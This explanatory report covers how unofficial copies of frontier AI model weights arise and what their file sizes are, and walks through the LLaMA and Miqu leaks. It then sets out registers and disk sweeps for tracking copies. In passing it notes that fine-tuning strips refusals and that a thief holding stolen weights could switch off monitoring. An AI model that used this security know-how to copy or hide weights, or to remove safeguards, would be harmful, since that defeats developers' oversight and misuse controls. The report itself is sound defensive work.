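# Limiting Unofficial Copies of Frontier Model Weights

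## What a copy of model weights is and how unofficial copies arise

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on huge amounts of text, measuring its errors and adjusting each number slightly. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who can read those files can copy them.

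Frontier companies, those whose models match or exceed the most capable of their time, often keep their weights private and sell access to the models over the internet. They still need many copies for their own work. A copy is official if the company has approved it and recorded its location, purpose and owner. Any other copy is unofficial, whether a thief, a researcher in a hurry or an automatic backup program made it.

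The distinction between official and unofficial copies matters only while the weights are private. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, points out that guarding particular copies of a published model has no further value, since anyone can download another. Users run published weights on their own hardware, where the developer can see little of what they do, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer that publishes some models may still need to protect the weights of others. OpenAI, for example, offers open-weight models but keeps others closed, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and the closed models' weights need strong protection.

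### What a weight file needs before it runs

To use a weight file, someone also needs the model's architecture (how the weights fit together, including the number and width of the layers and the order of the calculations), code to run the model, and enough computing power. RAND counts only the architecture and the computing power as real prerequisites. The code is seldom an obstacle, because free programs provide most of it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a developer that runs its models for its own staff and customers with an inference system built on one of these programs, vLLM.

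The architecture is also not much of a barrier to somebody who already has the file. RAND notes that it might be inferred from the weights. For example, *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of how to speed up one model's training, reports that the model's checkpoint stores its sub-networks, known as experts, in blocks of 512 by 1,280 by 2,560 numbers. A reader who opens such a file can learn the number of experts and the width of the layers from the dimensions alone.

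That leaves computing power, and running a model costs very little compared with training one. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), while training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are old, but the gap is so wide that the comparison holds even if they are inexact.

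Weights are easier to guard than an architecture in one respect, because most work with them does not require anyone to read the whole file. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between weights and research ideas, which exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and can leak through an overheard phone call. Weights are files in well-defined locations, so an organisation can gather them on a few guarded servers. An unofficial copy undoes this advantage by putting the weights outside those locations.

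### How large a copy is

The size of a weight file follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes when each parameter is stored at 16 bits, a usual precision for running a model. Engineers often compress weights by rounding each number to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits per number, the same model takes up half a terabyte. A trillion parameters is a realistic figure, since *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes training a model on that scale. Smaller models are also common. The trainer in *FlashNext-RL* sends out about 260 gigabytes of 16-bit weights at a time, or about 130 billion parameters.

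The 16-bit version, at 2 terabytes, is small for a storage server and could go unnoticed among other files. It does not fit on a laptop with a 1-terabyte disk, but the 4-bit version does. A pocket-sized 4-terabyte drive holds two copies of the 16-bit version or eight of the 4-bit version. Running a model is harder than storing it. The 16-bit weights alone would fill the memory of twenty-five 80-gigabyte processors, and the 4-bit weights would need seven. A copy on a laptop is therefore of little direct use to the laptop's owner, though it can be moved to a machine that can run it.

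RAND considers large file sizes helpful to defenders because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than a transfer of kilobytes. Over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second, 2 terabytes take about 44 hours and half a terabyte about 11. Copying to a local drive is much faster. *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on shrinking checkpoints, gives 3,500 megabytes per second as the theoretical write speed of a common type of solid-state drive, at which 2 terabytes take less than ten minutes. Real drives, especially external ones, are slower, but hardly slow enough to count as a safeguard. Large size also doesn't prevent accidental exposure. RAND recounts that in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, equal in size to nineteen copies of the trillion-parameter model, through an access token that granted more access than intended. The data included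 backups of employees' workstations.

### The forms a copy takes

A model can be stored on disk in several forms, not all of which give a working model. The sizes below are for a model with one trillion parameters.

| Form | Approximate size | Usable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone, 16 bits | 2 TB | Yes |
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | Yes, after extracting the weights |
| Compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 TB | Yes, usually with some loss of quality |
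| Fine-tuned version, all weights saved | 2 TB | Yes |
| Fine-tuning add-on saved separately | A small fraction of the model | Only together with the original weights |
| Differential checkpoint (changes since the last full save) | Varies | Only together with the full save |
| Some of the files from a set | Varies | Usually not, unless the rest turn up |
| Backup | Same as the original | Yes, if it restores and any encryption key is at hand |

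A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights, written during or after training. It is much larger than the model because it also stores other values used in training. In the standard set-up described in *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the 16-bit weights take 2 bytes per parameter. A more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, plus two running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter, take another 12. The total of 14 bytes agrees with *LLMTailor* (2026), which puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model. The running averages help someone resume training smoothly, but running the model requires only the 16-bit weights. A 14-terabyte checkpoint therefore contains a 2-terabyte model, which further rounding can reduce to half a terabyte.

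Incomplete copies are harder to judge. During training, the weights are spread over thousands of processors, and each saves its own piece, or shard. A single shard will not run, but two incomplete sets in different places may together contain all the weights. RAND, discussing attempts to reconstruct weights from a model's answers, leaves open whether a portion of the weights would be useful to an attacker. Until someone settles that question, it seems prudent to treat a partial set as a copy.

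A derived copy is a file made from the weights that keeps most of the model's abilities, such as a compressed, converted or fine-tuned version (fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose). Derived copies are easy to overlook because they may share almost no bytes with the original. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers is not a derived copy, because whoever trained it never had the weight file. RAND lists this technique, called distillation, as a separate threat.

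### From the training run to the customer

Copies begin to accumulate during training because large computer clusters often fail. Han and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 419 of 466 interruptions over 54 days were unexpected failures, nearly eight a day. Without saved states, each failure would erase all the training done so far. Developers therefore save checkpoints often, typically every few hundred training steps according to *BitSnap*. The paper gives the size of one checkpoint for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, as 2.3 terabytes.

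Different systems store the saved states in different places. *TierCheck* keeps recent changes in the memory of the machine and of a neighbouring machine, and periodically sends full checkpoints to remote storage. The copies in memory are lost when the power goes off, while those in remote storage stay until someone deletes them. For example, a hypothetical run of 100,000 steps that saves every 500 steps writes 200 full checkpoints. If the organisation keeps one in twenty, ten remain, and the last few may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

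After the first stage of training, most developers put the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a scoring method determines which attempts to reinforce. One group of machines usually generates the attempts while another updates the weights, so the second group must repeatedly send new weights to the first. In *FlashNext-RL*, they go to six inference engines (programs that run the model) after every step. The Laguna developers send them to every running replica after every second step. The two groups of machines may also arrange the weights differently. The system in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) exports a snapshot, converts it to the other layout and reloads it on each receiving machine. Training therefore routinely produces derived copies, which the people involved may not think of as copies.

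*Every Step Evolves* reports that early reinforcement-learning software passed checkpoints through shared file systems, with delays of tens of minutes, and that newer systems send the weights directly between processors. The engineers made the change for speed, but it probably also helps security. A checkpoint in a shared folder can be read by everybody with access to the folder, while a direct transfer into memory need not leave a file behind.

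Researchers then fine-tune the model, compare it with earlier versions and test compressed ones, and each experiment may produce a new set of files. Evaluators need a running model, but not necessarily their own copy. In the Laguna system, one inference library serves automated tests, internal users and paying customers. Serving customers then requires many machines, with each group of machines holding a full set of weights, and routine backups may duplicate whatever is on the disks they cover.

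Some official copies are held outside the developer's facilities, on a cloud company's servers or a customer's premises. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at the laboratory. The weights were delivered by hand. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), as quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, describes an OpenAI representative arriving with armed security and locked metal briefcases. A copy held far from the developer can still be official. This one had an approved purpose and a known destination, which a forgotten folder of weights on the developer's own research server may lack.

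RAND names five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public access over the internet, and deployment on another organisation's premises. The list omits staff laptops and personal accounts (an individual's cloud storage, email or code-hosting accounts), and the second of RAND's five security levels already rules out keeping weights on local devices. Copies can still end up in these places, and they would almost always be unofficial. For example, an engineer might take a compressed version home to debug a conversion script over the weekend, or put it in a personal cloud folder because the approved route takes a day.

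### Copies outside the security team's view

RAND's catalogue of ways to steal weights includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". Some of these copies are made on purpose, such as a backup or a research team's local copy, but the security team does not know about them or has not invested in protecting them. Others remain by accident and nobody knows they exist, such as leftover training checkpoints or a researcher's copy that was meant to be temporary. Either kind can make an otherwise thorough defence ineffective, because a thief can steal the weaker copy instead of attacking the stronger one.

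RAND's examples come from outside AI. A US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel on a laptop that was stolen. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment, where attackers accessed them. Several companies threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street containing details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen. These cases show that organisations lose track of copies, even of data they had good reason to guard. They don't show how often this happens with weights, which are bulkier than a personnel database and which fewer people have reason to carry around.

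RAND's entry concerns existing copies that a thief could steal, but thieves also make copies themselves. How to prevent further copies depends largely on why they arise. Someone who copies weights to steal or sell them already knows that it is forbidden, so another rule will achieve little; the organisation has to make copying technically difficult and watch for attempts. The engineer with the conversion script means no harm and would probably use an approved method if it were nearly as quick, so a better tool may do more good than a stern warning. Neither would prevent accidental copies, because nobody decides to make them. A backup program, for example, duplicates whichever folders it is configured to copy. The remedy is to correct its settings, set expiry dates for temporary files and search regularly for any remaining copies.

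The categories describe how a copy began, but a copy can later move from one to another. A researcher might make a local copy for convenience, then change teams and forget it, which makes it a leftover that nobody is looking after. The Veterans Affairs data began as a convenience copy and was then stolen, without anyone at the department making a second decision about it.

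## Why one copy of weights matters more than one copy of an ordinary record

Most large organisations have rules about which files to keep and for how long. Records managers developed these rules for letters, contracts, case files and databases. An AI company could apply some of them to weights, but their main purpose is to prevent the loss of information, and with weights the greater danger is usually that a copy gets out.

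### How records managers treat copies

The US National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) defines a federal record as information in any format that an agency creates or receives in the course of business and that is worth preserving, either as evidence of what the government did or for its content. The agency's authoritative version is the recordkeeping copy. When an agency archives its email, for example, the archived message is the recordkeeping copy and the same message in an employee's inbox is a non-recordkeeping copy.

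A convenience copy is one that somebody keeps only for reference, such as an employee's own copy of a procedure. The law excludes these copies from the definition of a record. National Archives' *Federal Records Management* distinguishes them from non-recordkeeping copies, which are still records. Whether a copy is a record depends on how people use it in their work, so several copies of one form can each be a record if each serves a separate purpose.

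A retention schedule sets how long an agency keeps each kind of record. Agencies may destroy temporary records when the retention period ends, and normally transfer permanent ones to the National Archives. The period depends mostly on how long the record stays useful. A programme directive may be useful for decades and an IT help-desk ticket for a few months, while files on a legal claim must be kept as long as somebody might still sue.

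All of these are reasons to keep something. Convenience copies matter little in such a system, because an extra copy of a procedure in a desk drawer does no harm and nobody needs to know it exists. However, the National Archives warns that lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests can reach even these copies. With weights, the convenience copy deserves the most attention, since it is probably the least protected and a thief can use it whether or not it counts as a record.

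Archivists recommend making extra copies, under the slogan "lots of copies keep stuff safe", or LOCKSS. The Society of American Archivists' *lots of copies keep stuff safe* traces the slogan to a Stanford University project for preserving online scholarly journals. The project took its idea from printed journals, which had survived because many libraries held them. The LOCKSS programme's *Preservation Principles* covers human error, malicious attack and the collapse of organisations as well as failing disks. The system also compares copies held by independent institutions with one another, rather than relying on a central list of file fingerprints, which an attacker could alter.

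APTrust's *Copy, Backup, Version, Replica* (2026) describes a common scale called the Levels of Digital Preservation. The first level calls for two complete copies in separate locations, and the second calls for three, with at least one in a different geographic area. The second copy brings most of the benefit. The Library of Congress (2013), explaining the same scale, called the difference between one point of failure and two "huge".

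Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of being lost in a year, independently of the others. The chance of losing every copy is then 0.25% with two copies and about 0.01% with three. But each additional copy also makes a leak more likely, because one leaked copy is enough to expose the weights. A developer that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training needs protection against loss too, so it should keep more than one copy, but the archivists' slogan is a poor guide to how many more.

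### How weights differ, and how far the difference holds

A complete copy of the weights contains everything the model can do, whereas most business files reveal only a small part of what a company knows. A stolen contract, for example, reveals the terms of one deal. RAND describes weights as the culmination of the computing power, data and research that went into training, and a thief who has them can skip that work. A customer database is closer to weights because a single copy is also complete, but its contents are fixed, while a running model produces new work on request, including work its developer never tested it on.

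Weights also differ from ordinary records in that people modify models as they pass them on. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), models with public weights often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across several countries, and their spread is hard to track. Leaked weights would presumably be modified and spread in the same way. The ability to make unlimited copies does little by itself to set weights apart, since any digital file can be duplicated without limit and a personnel database is much quicker to copy.

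The third difference is that a developer cannot control how a stolen copy is used. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and act on it. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it could do so partly because the models run on a system it oversees. A person running a stolen copy has no account to ban, and the filters and monitoring programs stay on the developer's servers. A thief who also obtained those programs could switch them off.

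Some safeguards are part of the weights themselves, because developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but further training can remove these refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of public text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a label for models whose refusals someone has removed. Someone who copies a checkpoint saved before refusal training doesn't need to remove any refusals.

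Copying an ordinary document off a server also removes it from its access controls and logs, but those controls mostly decide who may read it and can do little once an authorised person has done so. The developer of a closed model can let millions of people use it and still refuse particular requests or withdraw access later. Ordinary records have no real equivalent of this control, and the developer loses it over anyone who holds a leaked copy of the weights. This seems to be the most important of the four differences.

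Nobody can recall weights once they have spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about deliberately released weights, which anyone can download, study, modify, share and run on their own computers. A leak that reaches the public has the same effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the spread as irreversible. Its research priorities include tools for tracing harmful models, because prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public.

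Neither leaked weights nor leaked personal data can be recalled. A bank can reissue a card and a company can reset a password, but nobody can give a patient a new medical history. Developers likewise cannot disable a leaked model, so in this respect weights are like the most sensitive ordinary data. The difference between weights and records is therefore partly one of degree, and it depends on the model. The weights of a small, outdated model may well deserve less protection than a hospital's database.

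An organisation can still eliminate an unofficial copy that nobody else has taken. If an engineer has left one on a laptop, for example, deleting it resolves the problem. Once a stranger has the file, the organisation cannot undo the loss, however much it spends.

### How the chance of a leak grows

If each copy has a chance p of leaking in a given year, it has a chance of 1 − p of staying safe. If the copies leak independently, the chance that all n of them stay safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one leaks is the remainder:

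chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability differs between copies, each copy has its own factor, giving 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The following figures use invented probabilities for illustration.

| Copies | Chance that at least one leaks in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 copies at 0.5% each | 4.9% |
| 100 copies at 0.5% each | 39.4% |
| 5 guarded copies at 0.1% each and 1 laptop copy at 5% | 5.5% |
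| 4 guarded copies at 0.1% each and 1 laptop copy at 5% | 5.4% |
| 5 guarded copies at 0.1% each | 0.5% |

The first two rows show that many small risks can add up to a large one, but the other three matter more in practice. Deleting one of the guarded copies lowers the total risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, while deleting the laptop copy removes more than nine-tenths of it. With these numbers, the laptop copy is as dangerous as 51 guarded copies. An organisation that set a target for the number of copies could meet it by deleting well-protected backups and still be almost as exposed as before.

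The risk of a leak grows with the time a copy exists, just as it grows with the number of copies. If the laptop copy is forgotten and stays where it is for three years, its chance of leaking rises from 5% to about 14%. If someone deletes it after a month, the chance is about 0.4%.

Leaks are rarely fully independent. If one administrator's password opens ten servers, a thief who has it can take all ten copies, so the copies tend to leak together or not at all. If they always did, the chance of at least one leaking would be 0.5%, the same as for a single copy, instead of the 4.9% for independent leaks. But sharing a password may also make each copy more likely to leak, so the lower figure is not a reason to share passwords.

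However the copies are connected, the true figure lies between the largest individual chance and the sum of all the chances. For the hundred copies, that range is wide, from 0.5% to 50%. It is only 5% to 5.5% for the five guarded copies and the laptop, so the conclusion about the laptop holds whether or not the copies are independent.

Archivists want copies to be independent of one another. APTrust reproduces a guide that recommends storing copies with different organisations, in different places and on different hardware and software, so that a single event cannot destroy them all. For a secret, each of these measures adds a risk of exposure. Another organisation means more people with access, and another software system means another set of flaws for an attacker to find.

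The individual probabilities are the weak part of the calculation because nobody has published a reliable leak rate for weights. RAND asked experts to rate the feasibility of various attacks from 1 to 5, but the ratings describe a single operation against an average technology company and are not yearly probabilities. RAND adds that one attack is more likely to succeed when there are many attempts, and the same arithmetic applies to copies. Without reliable probabilities, the formula is better for comparing copies than for predicting a leak.

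### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model that became known as Miqu.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta offered the models to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who requested access and accepted a noncommercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta decided on requests case by case. Approved researchers received the actual weights, so complete copies soon existed on computers that Meta did not run.

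A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it on to others. Futurism inferred that the source was most likely a person with early access, which is plausible but does not identify anyone. Meta did not deny the leak, and said in a statement quoted by Boughedda that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

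Users quickly put the files on GitHub and Hugging Face as well, and Meta sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's powerful large language model leaks online* quotes a notice that GitHub passed on to one user, which called the upload an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". That user's page went offline, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned others against uploading the weights. The requests worked against pages on particular websites but could do little about BitTorrent, where the files sit on downloaders' own computers and no central host can remove them. CyberScoop found the model easily available through several torrents, and somebody had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

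Meta soon changed its policy for later models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, lists Llama 2 as an open-weight model released in July 2023 with some restrictions on use. Less than five months after the leak, anyone who accepted those terms could download a newer Meta model. This limited how long the leaked files gave their holders an advantage, but it did not recover them.

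The second leak came in January 2024, when files for an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared online and an anonymous user posted a link to them on 4chan, according to The Decoder. Some people suspected Mistral of leaking the model as a publicity stunt. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as saying that the files were a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

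The leaked weights were thus a customer's derived copy of a model that Mistral already considered old. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the copy still equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest published model, in most of the first community tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Tests by enthusiasts are rough evidence, but they suggest that neither age nor compression had made the model worthless. The watermark may have helped Mistral confirm where the files came from, but it did not stop anyone from using them.

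Mistral does not seem to have fought the leak as Meta did. Users argue about what Mistral had already said in a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*, so the page was still up after the company confirmed the leak. One user calls the leak a publicity win for Mistral. Another objects that the model was stolen, and that an early-access version might have had serious flaws that its developer had not yet fixed.

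Neither public account involves a break-in at the developer. Mensch attributed one leak to a customer's employee, and the most likely source of the LLaMA leak is someone Meta had approved. An official copy can therefore become the source of an unofficial one, so the developer depends on everyone who holds its files to protect them. The two cases are much weaker evidence of how often leaks happen. Both became known because somebody published the files, and a thief who wanted them for private use would have kept quiet. RAND's interviewees with national security experience said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

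### Whether expensive hardware limits the harm

Running a large model takes equipment that most people don't own, even when the file fits on a laptop. Someone who steals a laptop to resell it will probably never run the model stored on it, and may not notice the file.

Hardware is a smaller obstacle for people who want the model. They can rent processors by the hour, and a state or a large criminal group may already own enough. The person who leaks a model also doesn't have to be the one who runs it. Whoever posted LLaMA needed only an internet connection, and people with suitable computers ran it. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduces a message of 4 March 2023, about a day after the link appeared, from a user who had loaded the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end graphics card can provide.

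Hardware limits the scale of misuse. A thief with one set of processors can't serve millions of users, so schemes that need huge numbers of answers, such as flooding the internet with fake reviews, remain expensive. Limited hardware offers less protection against misuse that needs only a few good answers, such as help with one difficult step in making a weapon.

Open models also offer a cheaper alternative to stealing. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that they cost much less to run than the closed systems they match. A criminal who can legally download one has little reason to rent a rack of processors for a stolen model of the same quality. This argument is weaker the further open models lag behind closed ones.

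### How weights lose their sensitivity

Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. For each day, it found the latest date at which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

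The method counts close results in favor of open models. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

Suppose a company releases a model in January and open models match it in May. If the weights leak in February, everyone gains the model's abilities about three months early. A leak in June adds little, because an equally good model is already free to download. On this view, the harm of a leak is mostly lost time, including time defenders would have had to prepare. Old weights can still be used to do harm, but by then the same abilities are available elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned published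 Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. An old private model with the same skill would give an attacker little that GLM-5.3 doesn't.

But four months may be an underestimate. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

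The gap between open and closed models also varies by skill, which the average does not show. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the open model GLM-5.2 on cyberattack tasks in 2026 and placed it four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's cyber index put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. An organisation worried about cyberattacks should therefore use the cyber figures. It has no basis for assuming that open models have caught up in a skill that nobody has measured in them.

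Moreover, these comparisons start from models that the public can use. Epoch AI points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, sometimes for safety reasons. A stray checkpoint of an unreleased model may therefore be many months old and still more capable than anything on the market.

Old weights can also be sensitive for reasons other than general ability. If a developer built its current model by training an older one further, someone who studies the older weights may find weaknesses that the two share. A version fine-tuned on confidential documents may reproduce parts of them, even if it is much worse than newer models at everything else. The lag also depends on a handful of developers continuing to publish strong models, and it would lengthen if they stopped.

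Records managers have to judge when a file is no longer useful, but with weights someone also has to judge when the file is no longer dangerous. A fixed number of months can't determine that. It is more reliable to compare the model with the best open models on the skills that cause concern, and to check separately whether the file contains anything confidential.

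## Finding every copy and keeping a register

Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) commit to "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". The code's measure for this is a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds the parameters. The commitment applies to unreleased parameters, and signing is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

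This wording leaves most of the design to the developer. A list of devices and locations is less detailed than a list of copies. A research server with forty checkpoints could take up a single line, which would still be correct after someone added another checkpoint. The appendix with this objective also doesn't specify what to record about each copy, how to find unregistered copies (such as any on laptops), or how often to compare the list with what is on disk.

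### What a register entry contains

A register of copies needs a rule for what counts as a copy. A practical rule is that anything someone would have to delete separately gets its own entry. A model split into a hundred files is one copy. If a storage system keeps three duplicates of each file on different disks and removes all three when someone deletes the file, one entry covers them. A replica in a second data centre that someone has to delete separately gets another entry.

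The following entry is an illustration with invented details. It describes a compressed version of a trillion-parameter model.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 2, training step 96,000 |
| Fingerprint | Hash of each file and of each weight array, stored with the entry |
| Format | safetensors, 4-bit, 100 files, 0.5 TB |
| Location | Data centre B, research storage, folder /eval/heron2-4bit |
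| Device | Storage server RS-014, managed |
| Encryption key | Key number K-2291 |
| Owner | J. Lindqvist, evaluation team |
| Purpose | Measure how much accuracy the model loses at 4 bits |
| Parent copy | Entry 0417 (16-bit weights, same training step) |
| People with access | Six evaluators, two storage administrators |
| Expiry date | 30 November 2026 |
| Date last verified | 2 October 2026, fingerprint matched |

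The key field holds a number that identifies the key. The key itself belongs in a separate system, because otherwise anyone who read the register could decrypt the copy. The owner should be a person, even if an automated job or an AI agent created the copy, because someone has to be responsible for it when the expiry date arrives.

The parent field connects the entries into a family tree. If the security team learns that a thief has taken the copy in entry 0417, or that someone trained it on confidential documents, the team can follow the tree to every version made from it. The tree also exposes gaps in the register. If the job records show three conversions of entry 0417 but the register lists only two children, one copy is missing.

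The list of people with access has to include administrators, who can often read a file even though they have no use for it. Linking this field to the live access settings is better than typing the list, which becomes outdated when someone changes teams. The list also helps developers meet another commitment in the Code of Practice, to check at least every six months which people and programs may access the weights.

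The final field records when a person or program last opened the copy at its stated location and recalculated the fingerprint. Without this date, nobody can tell whether an entry is still accurate.

The hypothetical training run described earlier would need 200 entries, one for each checkpoint, and staff are unlikely to fill in twelve fields by hand for each. The program that saves a checkpoint should therefore also create its entry, and the program that deletes the checkpoint should close the entry. During reinforcement learning, when new weights may go to other machines after every step, one entry for the whole job is enough if the weights stay in memory. That entry should name the machines and the date the job ends.

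### Why the register needs protection

A thief who reads the register learns where every copy is and who can open it. The verification dates also show which copies nobody has checked in a long time. Most staff should therefore see only the entries they own, and very few people should be able to export the list.

Unauthorised changes to the register are just as dangerous. Someone could add an entry to make a stolen copy look official, or delete one to hide a copy's disappearance. A second person should approve any entry made by hand, and the history of changes should be kept on a system that the register's administrators can't edit. LOCKSS, a digital preservation system, avoids relying on a central list of fingerprints because someone could tamper with it. A developer can similarly keep a second list under different administrators and compare the two.

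Programs that search for copies don't need to read the register. They can submit a fingerprint and receive a yes or no, so a thief who breaks into a search program does not get the list of where the copies are.

### Searching the records first

A search for existing copies can begin with records the company already has, which are quick to read and show where copies should be.

The first records to check are the training and job logs. The software that assigns work to a computer cluster usually records who started each job and which folder received the results. An engineer can work out from a training job's settings how many checkpoints should exist. If ten should remain after a clean-up and the folder holds thirteen, three need explaining. Logs of conversion, compression and fine-tuning jobs name both the input and the output, which gives the register's parent field. But a researcher who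 copies a folder by hand doesn't create a job, so the logs miss the copies that people make for convenience.

Storage inventories can fill some of that gap. Most storage systems can list every file with its size and date, and sorting the list by size puts the weights near the top. The inventory has to include old versions, because some cloud services keep deleted files hidden for weeks or longer. It also has to cover every storage account, including any unknown to the security team. The finance department can supply the cloud bill, and any account on it that is missing from the security team's list is worth investigating.

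Access records show who has read the known copies. Anyone who duplicates a model has to read all of it, so a machine that read half a terabyte of weights in one night either ran the model or copied it. The investigator follows up on any machine that read the files without having a job to run. The records will not show a copy made before logging began or during a period whose logs have since been deleted.

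Backups and snapshots need a separate search because they preserve files that people believe they have deleted. A snapshot records the contents of a disk at one moment, so a file deleted on Tuesday is still in Monday's snapshot. Some backup programs keep a searchable list of file names, but others save an image of the whole disk, which somebody has to open to see what it contains. A quicker check is to compare the folders that the backup program covers with the locations in the register. Wherever they overlap, the backup probably holds a second copy that isn't in the register.

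The developer then asks for written statements from its partners, such as cloud companies, customers who host the model themselves and outside evaluators. A useful statement covers which versions the partner holds, where they are, whether backups include them, and whether anyone has compressed or fine-tuned them. These statements matter because the LLaMA and Miqu files probably came from people who had received them legitimately. A partner can report only the copies it knows about, and its security team may have missed some, so the developer learns more by also asking how the partner searched.

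### Sweeping servers and laptops

Some copies may leave no trace in the records, so the last step is to search the disks. A sweep program runs on each managed device and narrows the search in stages, starting with the test that uses the fewest resources.

File size is the quickest test because the operating system already stores it. A laptop may hold hundreds of thousands of files but only a few dozen larger than a gigabyte, mostly videos, datasets and virtual machines. The program should also add up the sizes in each folder. Otherwise it could miss a 0.5-terabyte model that somebody had split into ten thousand 50-megabyte pieces, perhaps only because an upload tool required small files.

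The next test checks the file format. A file in safetensors, a common format for weights, begins with a short header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of every array. Renaming the file to look like a video does not change the header. A program that reads only these first kilobytes can compare the array shapes with those of the company's private models and exclude the many public models that staff have downloaded. It should also recognise other formats, particularly GGUF, which people use to run compressed models on their own computers.

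This test fails on encrypted archives because they have no readable header. The program can report only that a large unreadable file exists, so somebody has to ask the owner what it contains. Ordinary disk encryption is less of a problem if the program runs on the device while the disk is unlocked. A scan from outside the device would find only scrambled data.

Only the files that pass these tests need a fingerprint. Computing one means reading the whole file, so fingerprinting every file on every device would be slow and disruptive.

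Attackers could target the sweep program because it can read every disk in the company. It should compute fingerprints on the device and send back only the fingerprints and each file's path and size. The program runs only on managed devices. For both legal and technical reasons, it mostly cannot search employees' own computers and personal accounts.

Each sweep should end by comparing the copies found on disk with the register, in both directions. Any copy without an entry is unofficial until someone decides otherwise. A registered copy that the sweep can't find is easier to overlook and may be more serious. The owner may have deleted the files and forgotten to record it, or someone may have moved them. The entry should stay open until someone finds out which happened, because closing it would erase the only clue.

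### Recognising identical and repackaged files

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from all the bytes in a file. Identical files always have the same hash, whatever their names, and a match is close to proof that two files are identical. But changing a single bit changes the hash completely, so a hash of the whole file finds only exact duplicates. It won't find a copy if someone has merged a hundred files into fifty or added a line of text to the header.

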